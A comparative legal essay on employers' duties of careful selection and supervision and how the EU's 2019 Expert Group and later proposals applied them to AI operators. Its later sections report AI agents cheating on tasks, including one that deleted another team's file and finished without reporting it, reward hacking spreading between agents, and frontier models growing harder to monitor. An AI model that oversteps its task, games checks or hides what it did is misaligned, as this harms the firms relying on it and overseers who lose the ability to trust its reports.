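# Employers' duties of careful selection and supervision applied to operators of AI systems

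## Fault in choosing and supervising employees

An employer whose staff injure someone may have to pay because it chose the wrong person for the job or failed to supervise that person's work. Lawyers in the civil-law tradition (the codified systems of continental Europe and the countries that followed them) call the first *culpa in eligendo*, fault in selection, and the second *culpa in vigilando*, fault in supervision. Some countries still base employers' liability on these ideas, while others make the employer pay however careful it was. The ideas came back into discussion in 2019, when *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed that operators of AI systems should have duties to choose, monitor and maintain them. It also proposed that an operator who uses autonomous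 technology in place of staff should be liable as an employer would be. The group was borrowing from rules about farmhands and factory workers, which differ considerably between countries.

Suppose a building company employs a crane operator who has a licence and has worked for ten years without an accident. The company checked both before hiring, explained the site to the operator, and has a foreman check the work regularly. The operator glances away while swinging a load, and it hits a woman walking past. The operator was careless and owes her damages, but may well be unable to pay for years of lost earnings, so she will want to sue the company. Does the company have to compensate her, even though she has no contract with it?

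If liability rests on the company's own fault, it depends on what the company did. Hiring an operator without checking for a licence would be fault in selection. Ignoring an operator's known bad habit, or never watching the operator at all, would be fault in supervision. Courts often add fault in instruction (*culpa in instruendo*), which here might mean failing to tell the operator that the pavement stays open during lifting.

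Under vicarious liability, by contrast, the company, as principal, pays because the operator, its auxiliary, committed a wrong in the course of the job, however well the company hired and supervised. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness by anyone, including the auxiliary, because the duty to pay attaches to a defined risk. For example, § 833 of the German Civil Code makes the owner of a pet dog strictly liable for a bite, however careful the owner was. A farmer whose working horse kicks someone can escape liability under the same section by proving careful supervision, and a German employer's position is very close to the farmer's.

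### Section 831 of the German Civil Code

Under § 831, in the English translation that the Federal Ministry of Justice provides, a person who "deploys another person to perform a task" is liable for damage that the other unlawfully inflicts on a third party when carrying it out. The injured woman therefore has to establish these facts about the operator before the company's own conduct is considered.

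The operator must be an auxiliary, someone who depends on the principal's instructions. Employees always qualify, according to the German lecture notes *§ 831 BGB und die Haftung für Hilfspersonen* (Rüfner, 2012). The instructions need not cover details, as the court held in a case about a botched brake repair that the University of Texas School of Law publishes in English. The harm must also arise from the task, not merely coincide with it. In a worked case for students at the University of Trier, the test is whether the task appreciably raised the risk of this sort of harm. Harm from swinging loads over a street clearly meets that test, but an operator's theft of a handbag during the lunch break does not.

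Finally, the operator's act must be unlawful but need not be blameworthy. The company can be liable even if mental illness rules out the operator's personal responsibility.

At this point the court presumes that the company was careless in choosing, equipping or supervising the operator, and that this carelessness led to the injury. Bezzenberger (2005), in *Schadensersatz-Haftung für Verrichtungsgehilfen*, a one-page scheme of the section, shows that the company can avoid liability by rebutting either presumption. Lawyers call this exculpation, and the company bears the burden of proof throughout.

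The principal's usual way to avoid liability is to prove that it took care. The statute mentions care in selecting the auxiliary and, where the principal has to provide equipment or manage the work, care in doing so. It does not use the word "supervision" here; lawyers read the duty to supervise into the reference to management. How much care is enough depends on the job, but the Trier case, in which a master painter's assistant splashed yellow paint on someone's property, requires at least that the principal actually made some check, both at selection and afterwards. The crane company can cite the licence, the clean record, the briefing and the foreman. On these facts it probably avoids liability, and the woman is left with her claim against the operator.

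A careless company can still escape liability if it proves that taking care would not have prevented the harm. For example, a company that hires a crane operator without asking for any documents is at fault in selection. But if those documents would have shown a licence and a clean record of ten years, a careful company would have hired the same person, and the accident would still have happened.

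The courts have added a further defence for cases where the auxiliary did nothing wrong. The leading decision, from 1957 and available in English from the University of Texas School of Law, concerned a man who fell while trying to board a tram. According to the defendants, he was drunk and had run after the moving tram, and the driver stopped at once on the emergency signal. The appeal court dismissed the claims against the driver and conductor but still held the tramway company liable for up to two thirds of the loss. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that people who follow the rules of road and rail traffic do not act unlawfully, even if someone gets hurt. § 831 does not apply without an unlawful act, but the company must prove that its staff behaved correctly. This seems right, because otherwise an employer would be liable for conduct that would have created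 no liability if the owner had been at the controls.

Where the company and the operator are both liable, § 840(2) requires the operator to bear the whole loss as between them. The rule is less harsh in practice. Wicke (2012) points out in *Vicarious Liability*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, that employees can often demand relief from their employer or are protected against recourse by the insurer.

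### Large firms and the duty to organise

A company with one crane and one boss has to prove that it chose and supervised the crane operator carefully. A company with several layers of management could meet this burden more easily, and the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1951) explained why in a case where an estate owner's manager sent a sixteen-year-old farmhand to transport gasoline with a cross-bred horse. The horse bolted and seriously injured the plaintiff. The appeal court held the owner liable, partly because he had taken no interest in the trip.

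The federal court sent the case back. Following the practice of its predecessor, the Reichsgericht, it reasoned that nobody can expect the head of a large enterprise to select and supervise every worker. In a staff hierarchy, the owner has to prove care only in choosing and supervising the senior employee whom the owner appointed. The main remaining question was therefore whether the owner had been careful about the manager, and the owner did not have to prove under § 831 that the manager had been careful about the boy.

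In the crane accident, the directors can therefore defend themselves by showing that they took care over the site manager, without showing anything about the operator. Critics at the time found this result perverse, and the BGH reported their case fairly. They argued that an owner who puts an intermediary in charge should also have to prove that the intermediary chose well. Otherwise a business with plenty of capital escapes liability, while the victim is left to sue senior employees who cannot pay large damages. The court replied that the Code draws no distinction by size of enterprise, that large enterprises already existed when the legislature passed it, and that the legislature would have written a special rule for them if it had wanted one. This is a respectable argument about the statute, but it does not answer the complaint about fairness.

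However, the same judgment requires even an owner who may leave daily oversight to a manager to set up a general system of supervision that keeps the business in order. If that system is defective, the owner is liable for their own fault under § 823(1), the ordinary provision on negligent injury, even if the manager was an excellent choice. The issue is then who was supposed to notice the problem, and how. For example, if nobody on the crane site had the job of closing the pavement during lifts, the fault lies in how the work was organised, however good the individuals were.

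Firms can meet this duty. In a claim over a transport of dangerous goods, brought after an explosion, the BGH (1996) confirmed that whoever has the power to organise a business must guard against dangers within it. It found no organisational fault because the firm had continuously had its staff trained and monitored since 1985. The presumption in § 831 does not carry over to § 823, so the victim generally has to prove what was wrong with the organisation, which is hard to see from outside.

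Courts also found other ways around exculpation. Under § 31, a company is liable for its governing bodies and senior representatives and cannot exculpate itself. In a case about a negligent credit reference, also available in English from the University of Texas School of Law, the judges applied that section to the head of a credit agency's Bonn office. Wicke credits the German courts with "an impressive display of ingenuity" in avoiding exculpation under § 831 and concludes that it hardly matters in practice. That may be slightly overstated, given how the explosion case ended, but an employer who relies only on having hired a good person is in a weak position.

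### Why contract law is stricter

Suppose the swinging load hits the woman and also smashes a window belonging to the client who ordered the lifting work. Because the client has a contract with the company, § 278 applies, which makes a party to a contract liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract as if the fault were its own. The company must therefore pay for the window even if it hired carefully, though it may owe the woman nothing for her injury.

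The reason is that someone who promises to do something remains bound to do it properly, even if they send somebody else to do it. The rule therefore covers independent contractors as well as employees, as Wicke explains, and other European systems reach the same result, with or without an express provision. The passer-by received no promise, so she can rely only on everyone's general duty not to injure others carelessly. Under German law, the company has met that duty if it chose and supervised its employees with care.

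Unlike § 831, § 278 requires the auxiliary to have been at fault, not merely to have acted unlawfully. This makes no difference to the victim in the ordinary case of a careless employee, but it helps the victim greatly that § 278 gives the employer no defence of careful selection and supervision. People therefore tried to extend § 278 to accidents between strangers. Judges did apply it to relationships that resemble contracts, such as the safekeeping of property by public authorities. In the 1951 case the BGH refused to go further, because the Code has its own provision for torts (wrongs outside contract), which allows that defence.

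### From Roman law to two families of rules

Both German sections derive from Roman law, though § 831 does so only distantly. In Rome the head of a household was liable for wrongs by family members and slaves, and could pay or hand over the culprit. Wicke describes this "noxal" liability alongside special actions against shipmasters, innkeepers and stablekeepers, who were liable for theft and damage by their workers, free or slave. None of these liabilities depended on careful selection. The model for § 278 was a text by the jurist Gaius about a column that broke in transit. It made the carrier responsible if the carrier, or the people the carrier had used for the job, were at fault.

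Noxal liability became obsolete along with slavery, and later jurists disagreed about how to fill the gap. Hugo Grotius would have limited a master's liability to the servant's unpaid wages. Johannes van der Linden would have required the master to be at fault. The view that prevailed in most of Europe, that the principal is liable for wrongs committed in the course of the assigned work, goes back to Bartolus in the fourteenth century and reached France through Robert-Joseph Pothier in the eighteenth. German lawyers of the nineteenth century instead held that nobody should pay damages without personal fault, and § 831 stems from that view.

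### The same accident in four other countries

In France, the crane company is liable even if it proves that it took care. Article 1242 of the Civil Code, numbered 1384 until 2016, makes masters and principals liable for damage that their servants and auxiliaries cause "in the functions" for which they employ them, according to the text in the Préfecture des Hautes-Alpes' *articles 1382 1383 1384 du Code Civil*. Because this liability is vicarious, the operator must have committed a wrong, as the operator did here.

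*Aux origines du nouvel article 1242 du Code civil* (Hamon, 2019) finds that the first draft of the article made employers liable only if they could have prevented the harm and had not. The legislative section of the Tribunat, a chamber that debated bills, objected when it received the text shortly before adoption. One member, unnamed in the records, warned that employers would escape liability simply by being absent. The drafters then removed the defence for employers but kept it for parents, teachers and craftsmen with apprentices. The speeches presenting the law in 1804 still justified employers' liability in terms of fault. Treilhard spoke of people who had to blame themselves for weakness, a bad choice or negligence, and Tarrible added that liability would keep superiors alert to their inferiors' conduct. The French legislature therefore treated bad selection as a reason for liability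 but did not let employers avoid liability by showing that they had selected well.

Modern lawyers tend to offer other grounds. A course by the French online law school UNJF prefers the idea that the employee represents the employer. Wicke stresses that the employer gains from dividing up the work, can insure, and can pass the cost on in prices. Both arguments apply equally to careful employers, which may be why most European codes take the same position as France.

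**Austria.** The company almost certainly does not pay. Under § 1315 of the Austrian code, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 1315 ABGB*, a person who uses an unfit helper, or knowingly uses a dangerous one, is liable for the harm the helper does in that capacity. The woman has to prove that the operator was unfit, and the accident alone does not prove it, because the Austrian Supreme Court, the OGH (1950), held that a single lapse of attention does not make a person unfit. An unsupervised worker counts as unfit for that reason only if it is proved that they can do the job only under proper supervision. If the operator had been incompetent all along, the company would be liable even if it had not known. The OGH (1973) called § 831 of the German code the counterpart of § 1315, except that in Germany the employer's fault is presumed and the employer bears the burden of proof.

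**Poland.** The outcome depends on whether the operator takes orders from the principal. Article 430 of the Polish Civil Code applies when a person, on their own account, entrusts a task to someone who is under their direction and must follow their instructions. The principal is then liable for the subordinate's fault, even if it chose the subordinate carefully, so the crane company pays as it would in France. Article 429 covers tasks given to others more generally, where choosing is most of what the principal does. Under that article, the principal is liable unless it was not at fault in the choice or gave the task to a person or firm that does such work professionally. A property developer who brings in a specialist crane firm can therefore normally direct the injured woman's claim to that firm.

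**Switzerland.** Article 55 of the Code of Obligations resembles § 831. The employer is liable unless it proves that it took all the care the circumstances required, or that the damage would have happened anyway. The Federal Supreme Court held in an older decision, included in the University of Bern's collection, that the employee need not be at fault. Swiss lawyers traditionally divide the required care into selection, instruction and supervision, and under these three duties the crane company seems to avoid liability.

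A decision of 9 October 1984, BGE 110 II 456, extended the list. Omnilex's *Haftung des Geschäftsherrn für Schäden aus Produktemängeln* reproduces the judgment in German. Building workers were lifting a 690-kilogram concrete manhole frame with an excavator when one of its two suspension loops tore out, and the frame fell and crushed a man's right foot. He sued the manufacturer. An expert found that the loop was set in the concrete at a twist of about 35 degrees, which put most of the load on one end, and that its ends were unequal in length and not fully surrounded by concrete. None of this was visible from outside. A knock with a trowel while the concrete was setting could have shifted the loop.

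The cantonal court in Bern dismissed the claim because the workers were experienced, the foreman made spot checks, and it was unrealistic to have someone watch them all day. The Federal Supreme Court agreed with nearly all of this. It accepted that the firm could rely on its long-serving workers and that stricter instructions would not have prevented the slip. But it still held the manufacturer liable, because it considered that an employer's duty of care under article 55 also includes organising the work sensibly and, where necessary, doing a final check of the product, if this can prevent harm to others.

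The manufacturer replied that it moved every frame around the yard by its loops, which came close to a test. But a real test would use more than the normal load, and it proved little that this loop had held at least twice before. The judges recognized that a heavy test might loosen the loop without leaving a trace. They did not decide how a suitable check would work, because if the firm could not or would not test the loops, it had to choose a design in which a loop would almost certainly hold even when a worker had made a mistake. Such a design was cheap. The firm itself had begun bending the loop ends into barbs in 1979 or 1980, and it later used three loops instead of two on frames of this kind.

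*Federal Supreme Court, 9 October 1984 (Schachtrahmen-case)*, a summary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, describes the decision as setting a much more severe standard than the one before it. The judges were somewhat more guarded. They warned against judging precautions with hindsight, and against holding every workshop to the standards that writers had demanded of automated mass production. They gave weight to the fact that a small mistake in the factory could maim someone on a building site, and that the manufacturer must have known this.

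The same reasoning could count against the crane company. It chose its operator well, and no amount of careful selection or supervision can rule out a moment's inattention. But a Swiss court would probably also ask whether the company had put a barrier across the pavement or fitted a stop to keep the boom from swinging over it.

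## The 2019 Expert Group's duties for AI operators

The European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, in two formations. One dealt with the Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes producers pay for harm from defective products. The other, the New Technologies Formation, wrote the report on AI. It had sixteen members and met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. The Commission wanted to know whether existing liability rules still suited technologies such as AI and advanced robotics. The members could recommend changes to national or EU law, but only on liability outside contract. They worked from national laws and a few use cases, including self-driving cars, smart homes and drones.

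The Expert Group's report has no legal force. The members wrote as independent experts, and the Commission accepted no responsibility for how the text might be used, so its 34 findings matter only as far as legislators and courts adopt them. The group concluded that national laws already give victims at least basic protection, but that AI systems are opaque and can change through updates and learning, which may make a justified claim hard to win or leave the loss with the wrong person.

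Under the findings, an operator could be liable in three ways. Strict liability would cover technology that moves among the public and can typically do significant harm, such as vehicles, drones and heavier delivery robots. One of the group's examples is a factory robot carrying heavy parts that leaves its path when its sensors malfunction and runs into someone on the street. The experts thought strict liability mostly unsuitable for smart-home appliances and for robots that stay in one place, such as surgical robots. Fault liability would apply to any operator who breaches a duty of care. Finally, an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of staff would be liable to the same extent as an employer under the relevant national law.

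A victim may use more than one of these routes. Strict liability often caps damages and typically covers only injury and property damage, so someone whose losses exceed the cap would have to prove fault to recover the rest.

### Who counts as an operator

Traffic laws usually hold the owner, keeper or driver of a vehicle liable. The group discussed at length whether strict liability for new technologies should fall on such people or on producers. As cars drive themselves, a larger share of accidents will result from malfunctions rather than human error, and the producer is best placed to prevent malfunctions. But the owner still decides when and where to use the car and benefits from using it. A producer who had to buy insurance would also pass the cost on to owners in the price.

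The Expert Group chose the more flexible term "operator", which finding 10 defines as the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from its use. Control can range from switching a system on to deciding what it does next.

A single system can have several operators. The frontend operator of a self-driving car is its owner, who decides whether to take it shopping or on a business trip. The backend operator is the company that keeps updating the software and maps and decides when the car needs maintenance. Finding 11 places strict liability on whichever of them has more control over the risk. The group did not base the choice on who benefits more, because benefit is often very hard to quantify. It also wanted legislators to specify in advance who is liable where they could, for example by making the provider that runs and registers a highly automated car liable for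 it.

Finding 11 divides only strict liability between operators. The duties of care in finding 16 apply to operators without such a division, so they presumably bind both the company that runs a system from the backend and the business that uses it.

### Choosing, monitoring and maintaining

Under Finding 16, operators should choose the right system "for the right task and skills", monitor it, and maintain it. The skills are the operator's own, so a system that suits the task may still be the wrong choice for a firm with nobody able to run it. Monitoring includes the organisation around the system, much as German courts expect a large employer to have a working system of supervision. Maintenance includes safety checks and repairs.

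The group illustrated these duties with a retailer that keeps its delivery drones flying during a foreseeable heavy storm. A strong wind hits one drone, which falls and severely injures a passer-by. The retailer may be strictly liable for the risks inherent in drones, but it is also at fault because it did not stop the flights. If the storm had been unforeseeable, only the strict liability would remain.

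This example doesn't fit neatly under any of the three duties, though knowing when to switch a system off may be the most important precaution in practice. The drone may have been well chosen and well maintained. One could say that the retailer monitored it badly, or that delivering in a storm is a different task and the drone was the wrong system for it. The experts did not need to decide, because they offered the three duties as examples from a wider range.

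In another example, an airline buys a plane whose autopilot has a new AI component. In very exceptional circumstances, the software can crash the plane unless the pilot disables it by hand. The airline has to learn about the feature, monitor the plane, and ensure that its pilots are trained and share their experience of the software. Much of this is ordinary supervision of staff, because the airline is responsible for its pilots as well as the plane.

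Finding 17 requires producers to design, describe and market their products so that operators can carry out their duties, and to monitor the products once they are on the market. An airline can hardly train its pilots for a danger it doesn't know about, so in the autopilot case the manufacturer is primarily responsible for warning the airline and perhaps for offering the training. The group still left the risk of insufficient skills with operators, but thought it unfair to exempt producers from responsibility as technology becomes harder to master. If the manufacturer had not disclosed the feature, the airline would have a good argument that it was not at fault, and the victims' families would do better to sue the manufacturer.

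### Who has to prove fault

A victim who relies on fault normally has to prove that the operator breached a duty of care, and did so intentionally or negligently. With new technology, if no statute specifies how carefully an operator must monitor a system, the victim also has to persuade the court what the standard should be.

Finding 27 would shift the burden of proof to the operator in some of these cases. The victim must first prove that the technology caused the harm. The operator must then disprove fault if establishing the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult and costly for the victim. Separate findings would shift the burden where the operator withholds logs, or where someone has broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

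In the storm case, a court might well refuse to shift the burden, because weather records are easy to obtain and the retailer's decision to fly is clear. The autopilot case is a better candidate for shifting it, because evidence of what the airline knew about the software and told its pilots would be in internal files, and an outsider would need an expert to say what a careful airline does with such a system.

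Under finding 27, a German victim harmed by a machine would get help with proof only after showing that proof was unreasonably hard. This is less favourable to victims than § 831, which presumes fault automatically.

### How far the duties come from employment law

The Expert Group's report gives little support for reading finding 16 as *culpa in eligendo* and *culpa in vigilando* with a machine in the employee's place. Neither term appears in the report. The only phrase of this kind is *culpa in contrahendo*, fault in negotiating a contract, in a passage on financial algorithms. The report does describe employers' fault in selecting and supervising staff, in plain English and with § 831 as an example, but only in its survey of existing law.

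The Expert Group introduced finding 16 by referring to machines, noting that operators of more traditional technologies already owe duties concerning the choice of equipment, the organisation around it and its maintenance. Courts in many countries have raised these duties so far that fault liability is hard to distinguish from strict liability, and the group expected new technologies to raise them further. Its analysis of fault likewise treats an AI system as a tool. A person can be at fault in deciding to act at all, in using a tool for the job, in choosing that particular tool, or in how they use and monitor it. Employees appear in the proposals only in finding 18, which concerns technology that replaces staff.

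So the group borrowed from employers' liability in finding 18, while finding 16 extends the law on machines and only resembles the older doctrines. The resemblance is still informative because courts have long experience of judging whether someone chose and supervised with care. But the duties in finding 16 do not depend on it, so someone who shows that an AI system is nothing like an employee has an argument against finding 18, but the retailer still has a duty to ground its drones.

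### Objections to the scheme

The most thorough criticism comes from Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in their paper *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. They accept much of the group's analysis of the problem but reject several of its proposed solutions. They object to the structure around the duties to choose, monitor and maintain rather than to the duties themselves.

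Bertolini and Episcopo argue that "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" is not a usable legal category. It covers robot vacuum cleaners, trading software and medical expert systems, which have no defining feature in common and raise different concerns. Existing law treats doctors, financial intermediaries and drivers separately, and they see no reason to change this just because all of them now use AI. This is a serious objection to a single regime of strict liability. It has less force against finding 16, because what a duty of care requires depends on the circumstances, and careful monitoring of a vacuum cleaner may require very little. The Expert Group itself also said that no single solution could suit every risk.

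They also find the line between high and low risk close to circular, since the group never specified how severe or frequent the harm must be. A doctor who uses diagnostic software might learn only in court which standard of liability applies. They do not see why public places should matter so much either, when a smart-home device can burn down a house with guests inside. The fire example seems to show the weakness of the group's criteria, which concentrate on heavy objects in motion. The uncertainty matters somewhat less because fault liability applies to both high and low risk, so an operator unsure of its category at least knows that it has to take care. The guests' families could also sue the producer if the device was defective, but they would not have the easier claim against its operator.

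On proof, Bertolini and Episcopo object that "disproportionate difficulties" is too vague a test and that national courts would apply it differently. Access to logs would not help much either, because paying an engineer to interpret them is not worthwhile for a small claim. The group argued that a clear rule on the burden of proof would make outcomes more predictable than the devices courts use now. But finding 27 isn't a very clear rule, because the parties would first have to argue about whether proof was unreasonably hard. A presumption that applied in every case would avoid that argument.

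They also object that the group added operators to the list of possible defendants without explaining how their liability fits with the producer's. After a self-driving car crashes, the victim might face a producer, a backend operator, an owner and a driver, and end up suing the one with the least money. Bertolini and Episcopo would rather have one party, identified in advance, who pays first and insures against the risk. The group did want legislators to name a single strictly liable operator where possible, and it allowed whoever pays to recover from others who contributed to the harm. But the problem remains for fault liability, since the airline in the autopilot case can blame the manufacturer for failing to warn it, while the manufacturer can blame the airline for failing to read the manual.

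### From Parliament's draft to the withdrawn directive

The duties came closest to becoming EU law in October 2020, when the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation and attached a complete draft. Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems, listed exhaustively in an annex, would be strictly liable even if they proved due diligence. Their liability for death or injury would be capped at two million euros.

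For all other systems, article 8 of the European Parliament's draft made the operator liable for fault, with fault presumed. The operator could avoid liability by proving that it had done all of the following:

- selected a suitable system for the right task and skills;
- put it into operation properly;
- monitored its activities;
- maintained its reliability by regularly installing all available updates.

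The wording follows finding 16, but the structure is that of § 831, and the resolution uses the word "exculpate". Parliament moved the duties closer to employers' liability than the experts had, and the parties would no longer have to argue over whether proof was unreasonably hard. Article 8 was stricter than the German rule in one respect, because it does not list the defence that taking care would have made no difference. An operator also could not plead that the system had acted autonomously.

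The draft also indicated how an operator might prove its care. A court should presume careful selection if the system had a certificate under a recognised scheme, and careful maintenance if the operator had installed every update from the producer. For care during operation, the operator would have to show that it had regularly monitored the system and told the manufacturer about possible irregularities. This would give businesses welcome certainty, but there is a risk that they would treat documentation as a substitute for care. For example, the retailer in the storm could be at fault for launching its drone even if the drone was certified and had the latest software.

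The European Commission was more cautious in its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022). It explicitly declined to reverse the burden of proof, reasoning that higher liability risks might hamper innovation and slow the adoption of AI. Businesses had opposed a reversal in the consultation. Victims would still have to prove fault, but if a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would presume a breach of duty.

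The proposal instead made causation easier to prove. If the victim proved a relevant fault and that the system's output caused the damage, the court would presume that the fault had led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The defendant could rebut the presumption. Under Article 4(3), users of high-risk systems were at fault if they did not use or monitor the system according to its instructions, did not suspend its use where appropriate, or fed it data irrelevant to its purpose.

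The duty to suspend use resembles the drone case, and the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the proposal gave the similar example of a delivery drone operator who ignores the instructions for use. The presumption would add little if a drone fell in a storm, because the cause would be clear. It would help more where a firm had neglected its monitoring and nobody could tell whether a person watching would have prevented the error. Article 4(3) did not mention the choice of system. The Commission left that to national law, noting that a national duty of care might require users to choose a system with particular characteristics for certain tasks.

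Even this modest version was never adopted. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the proposal, records that work stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act and resumed in 2024 with an updated text. The Commission then announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In May 2025, Parliament's Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, while the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur, Axel Voss, was still planning a draft report for June. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, and in December the Legal Affairs Committee declined to take the Commission to court over it.

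The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software as well as physical goods. But operators remain subject to national fault law and any national rules on strict liability or liability for staff. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions and monitor the system, but it gives victims no claim for compensation. The passer-by injured in the storm would therefore normally depend on the law of the country where the drone hit her. In Germany, if she relied on the retailer's own negligence under § 823, she would generally have to prove that the retailer should have stopped flying the drone.

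## What choosing and supervising an AI system with care involves

Finding 16 of the Expert Group's report lists the operator's duties but does not specify how much care each requires. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025) holds that an employer's duties of selection, instruction and supervision also apply in principle to technical devices, including AI systems. To determine how much care is required, she relies on the German Federal Court of Justice's test of whether a given precaution was possible and reasonable.

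A precaution is possible if established expert knowledge includes a solution that works in practice. Whether it is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, especially the size of the risk and the economic effects of the precaution. The court developed these criteria mainly for manufacturers, but Mayrhofer sees no reason to limit them to manufacturers. Because the test depends on the state of research, what counts as careful use of AI can change within a year or two.

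### Choosing a system

The crane company could check a licence and a ten-year record without accidents. Employers with less information ask for references and hire on probation. An AI system has no former employers to give a reference, and its sales material comes from the seller, so the closest substitute is an independent test.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, publishes such tests. One measures how often AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2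 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

With differences this large, a firm that gives an agent access to customers' files without checking such figures is like an employer who never asks for the licence. The brand is a poor substitute for the figures, since two Google models from November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. But the figures cover only the behaviour that Gray Swan tested, so an insurer cannot tell from them whether a model can read a dentist's invoice.

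The insurer needs to run its own trial for that, and the trial can cover far more cases than any employee's probation. The insurer can run the system on last year's claims and compare the results with decisions it now knows to be right. The trial needs to be large because good systems rarely fail. A system that gets 3% of cases wrong has a 40% chance of passing a trial of 30 cases without a mistake. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.5%, the insurer would need about 600 cases in a row without a mistake.

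Choosing an AI system with care also involves testing it more than once on the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model got wrong, so 86% is not an estimate of reliability in office work. Still, an operator can't assume, as an employer can of a person, that a system that reads an invoice correctly on Monday will read the same invoice correctly on Tuesday.

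A single run can also hide the difference between two candidates. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), two OpenAI models had first-run scores with overlapping margins of error. Over repeated runs on one set of 25 problems, GPT-6-Astra solved every problem every time, while GPT-6-Sol was that consistent on only 16.

A firm's trial of an AI system has to resemble the job the system will do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate do so, and the rate was 94% if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Testing one agent alone is therefore not an adequate trial if the firm will have fifty working on a shared record.

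### Instructing the system and the people who use it

An AI system, like a new employee, needs instructions that cover the task, its limits and its dangers. Some limits are easier to enforce on an AI system. A claims handler who may not pay out more than €5,000 might do it anyway, but an AI system cannot if the limit is built into the payment software and not just written in a prompt.

The staff who work with the system also need instructions, mainly on when to trust it, which is Mayrhofer's focus. People can rely on AI too much and accept wrong output, or too little and reject output that is better than their own judgement. Her evidence comes from experiments published between 2015 and 2023, before current models, but the human habits they studied have probably changed less than the technology.

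On under-reliance, Mayrhofer cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants predicted outcomes such as business students' performance and could take advice from a person or a statistical model. Those who had seen the model make mistakes tended to choose the person, even if they had also seen the model do better. In a 2019 study by Yeomans and colleagues, a machine was better than people at picking jokes that participants found funny, but participants still rated an adviser more highly when they believed it was human. A fuller explanation of how the system worked improved their view of it.

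Mayrhofer derives from this several measures a principal can take. It can tell staff how well the system and people each perform the task, explain how the system reaches its results, and make clear how much depends on the decision. Hiding the system's past mistakes, or presenting its advice as a colleague's, could make staff trust it more, but the law does not generally require such deception and may forbid it.

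Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an American commentary, would also require training for system failures. Under this standard, a hospital that uses diagnostic AI would be negligent if it never gave its staff simulations in which the system makes mistakes. Htin compares this to the Sriwijaya Air crash of 2021, in which the pilots did not watch their engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. The requirement seems fair where lives are at stake. But Mayrhofer points out that staff may stop trusting a system after seeing it fail, even where it is reliable, or stop checking it after seeing it succeed.

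### Monitoring the system's work

A foreman makes fewer spot checks as a worker proves reliable. Firms that use AI often go further on paper and have a person approve every output. Mayrhofer reports discouraging experimental results on whether this catches mistakes.

Jussupow and colleagues (2021) had physicians make diagnoses from radiological data. The physicians were right about 77% of the time without advice and about 90% of the time with correct advice from an AI system, but incorrect advice lowered their accuracy to about 55%. The task was hard enough that they could be excused for deferring, so Liel and Zalmanson (2022) chose a task that nearly anyone can do, picking which of three items matched a fourth in length. People without advice were right in 98% of cases. People who received wrong advice followed it in 27% of cases if they thought it came from an AI system, and in 19% if they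 thought it came from other people.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign of this effect in school-board decisions about employing teachers, perhaps because people doubt that algorithms are good at such decisions. The problem could be worse in routine work than in the experiments, because a reviewer who sees one error in 200 cases has little reason to stay alert. Htin argues that people are bad at passively watching a system that is nearly always right.

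Several changes might help reviewers catch wrong advice. In the physicians' study, people seemed to ignore wrong advice more often if they had already formed a view, so a firm could have its reviewers write down their own assessment first. Participants in the other experiment followed wrong advice less often when a second AI system gave the right answer, and seemed to do better when they believed the task was important. Mayrhofer treats all of these as possible measures. That may be a little generous, since a handful of experiments may not amount to the "assured expert knowledge" that the Federal Court of Justice has in mind. Also, if reviewers work out every case before looking at the system's answer, the firm saves hardly any time.

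Sometimes no human reviewer can check an AI system's output directly. Htin notes that if a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't confirm its findings by looking at the same image. The hospital then has to monitor the system using later results, such as biopsies, much as an employer judges a specialist by outcomes.

The Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have excluded claims where an AI system only advised the person who made the harmful decision. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace the harm to that person. Mayrhofer objects, convincingly, that the person's influence may be illusory and that the victim's real difficulty is showing which duty someone breached and that complying with it would have prevented the harm. This is hard to show because outsiders rarely know how a firm has organised its reviews.

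Firms can also use one AI system to check another, but rejecting bad work may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. It seems sensible to delete rejected work from any record that other agents can read, a precaution a foreman doesn't normally have to consider. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

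### Maintaining the system after an update

An employee may forget things or pick up bad habits, but remains the same person. With an AI product, an update can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the product's name, so that the system the firm carefully tested is no longer the one it uses.

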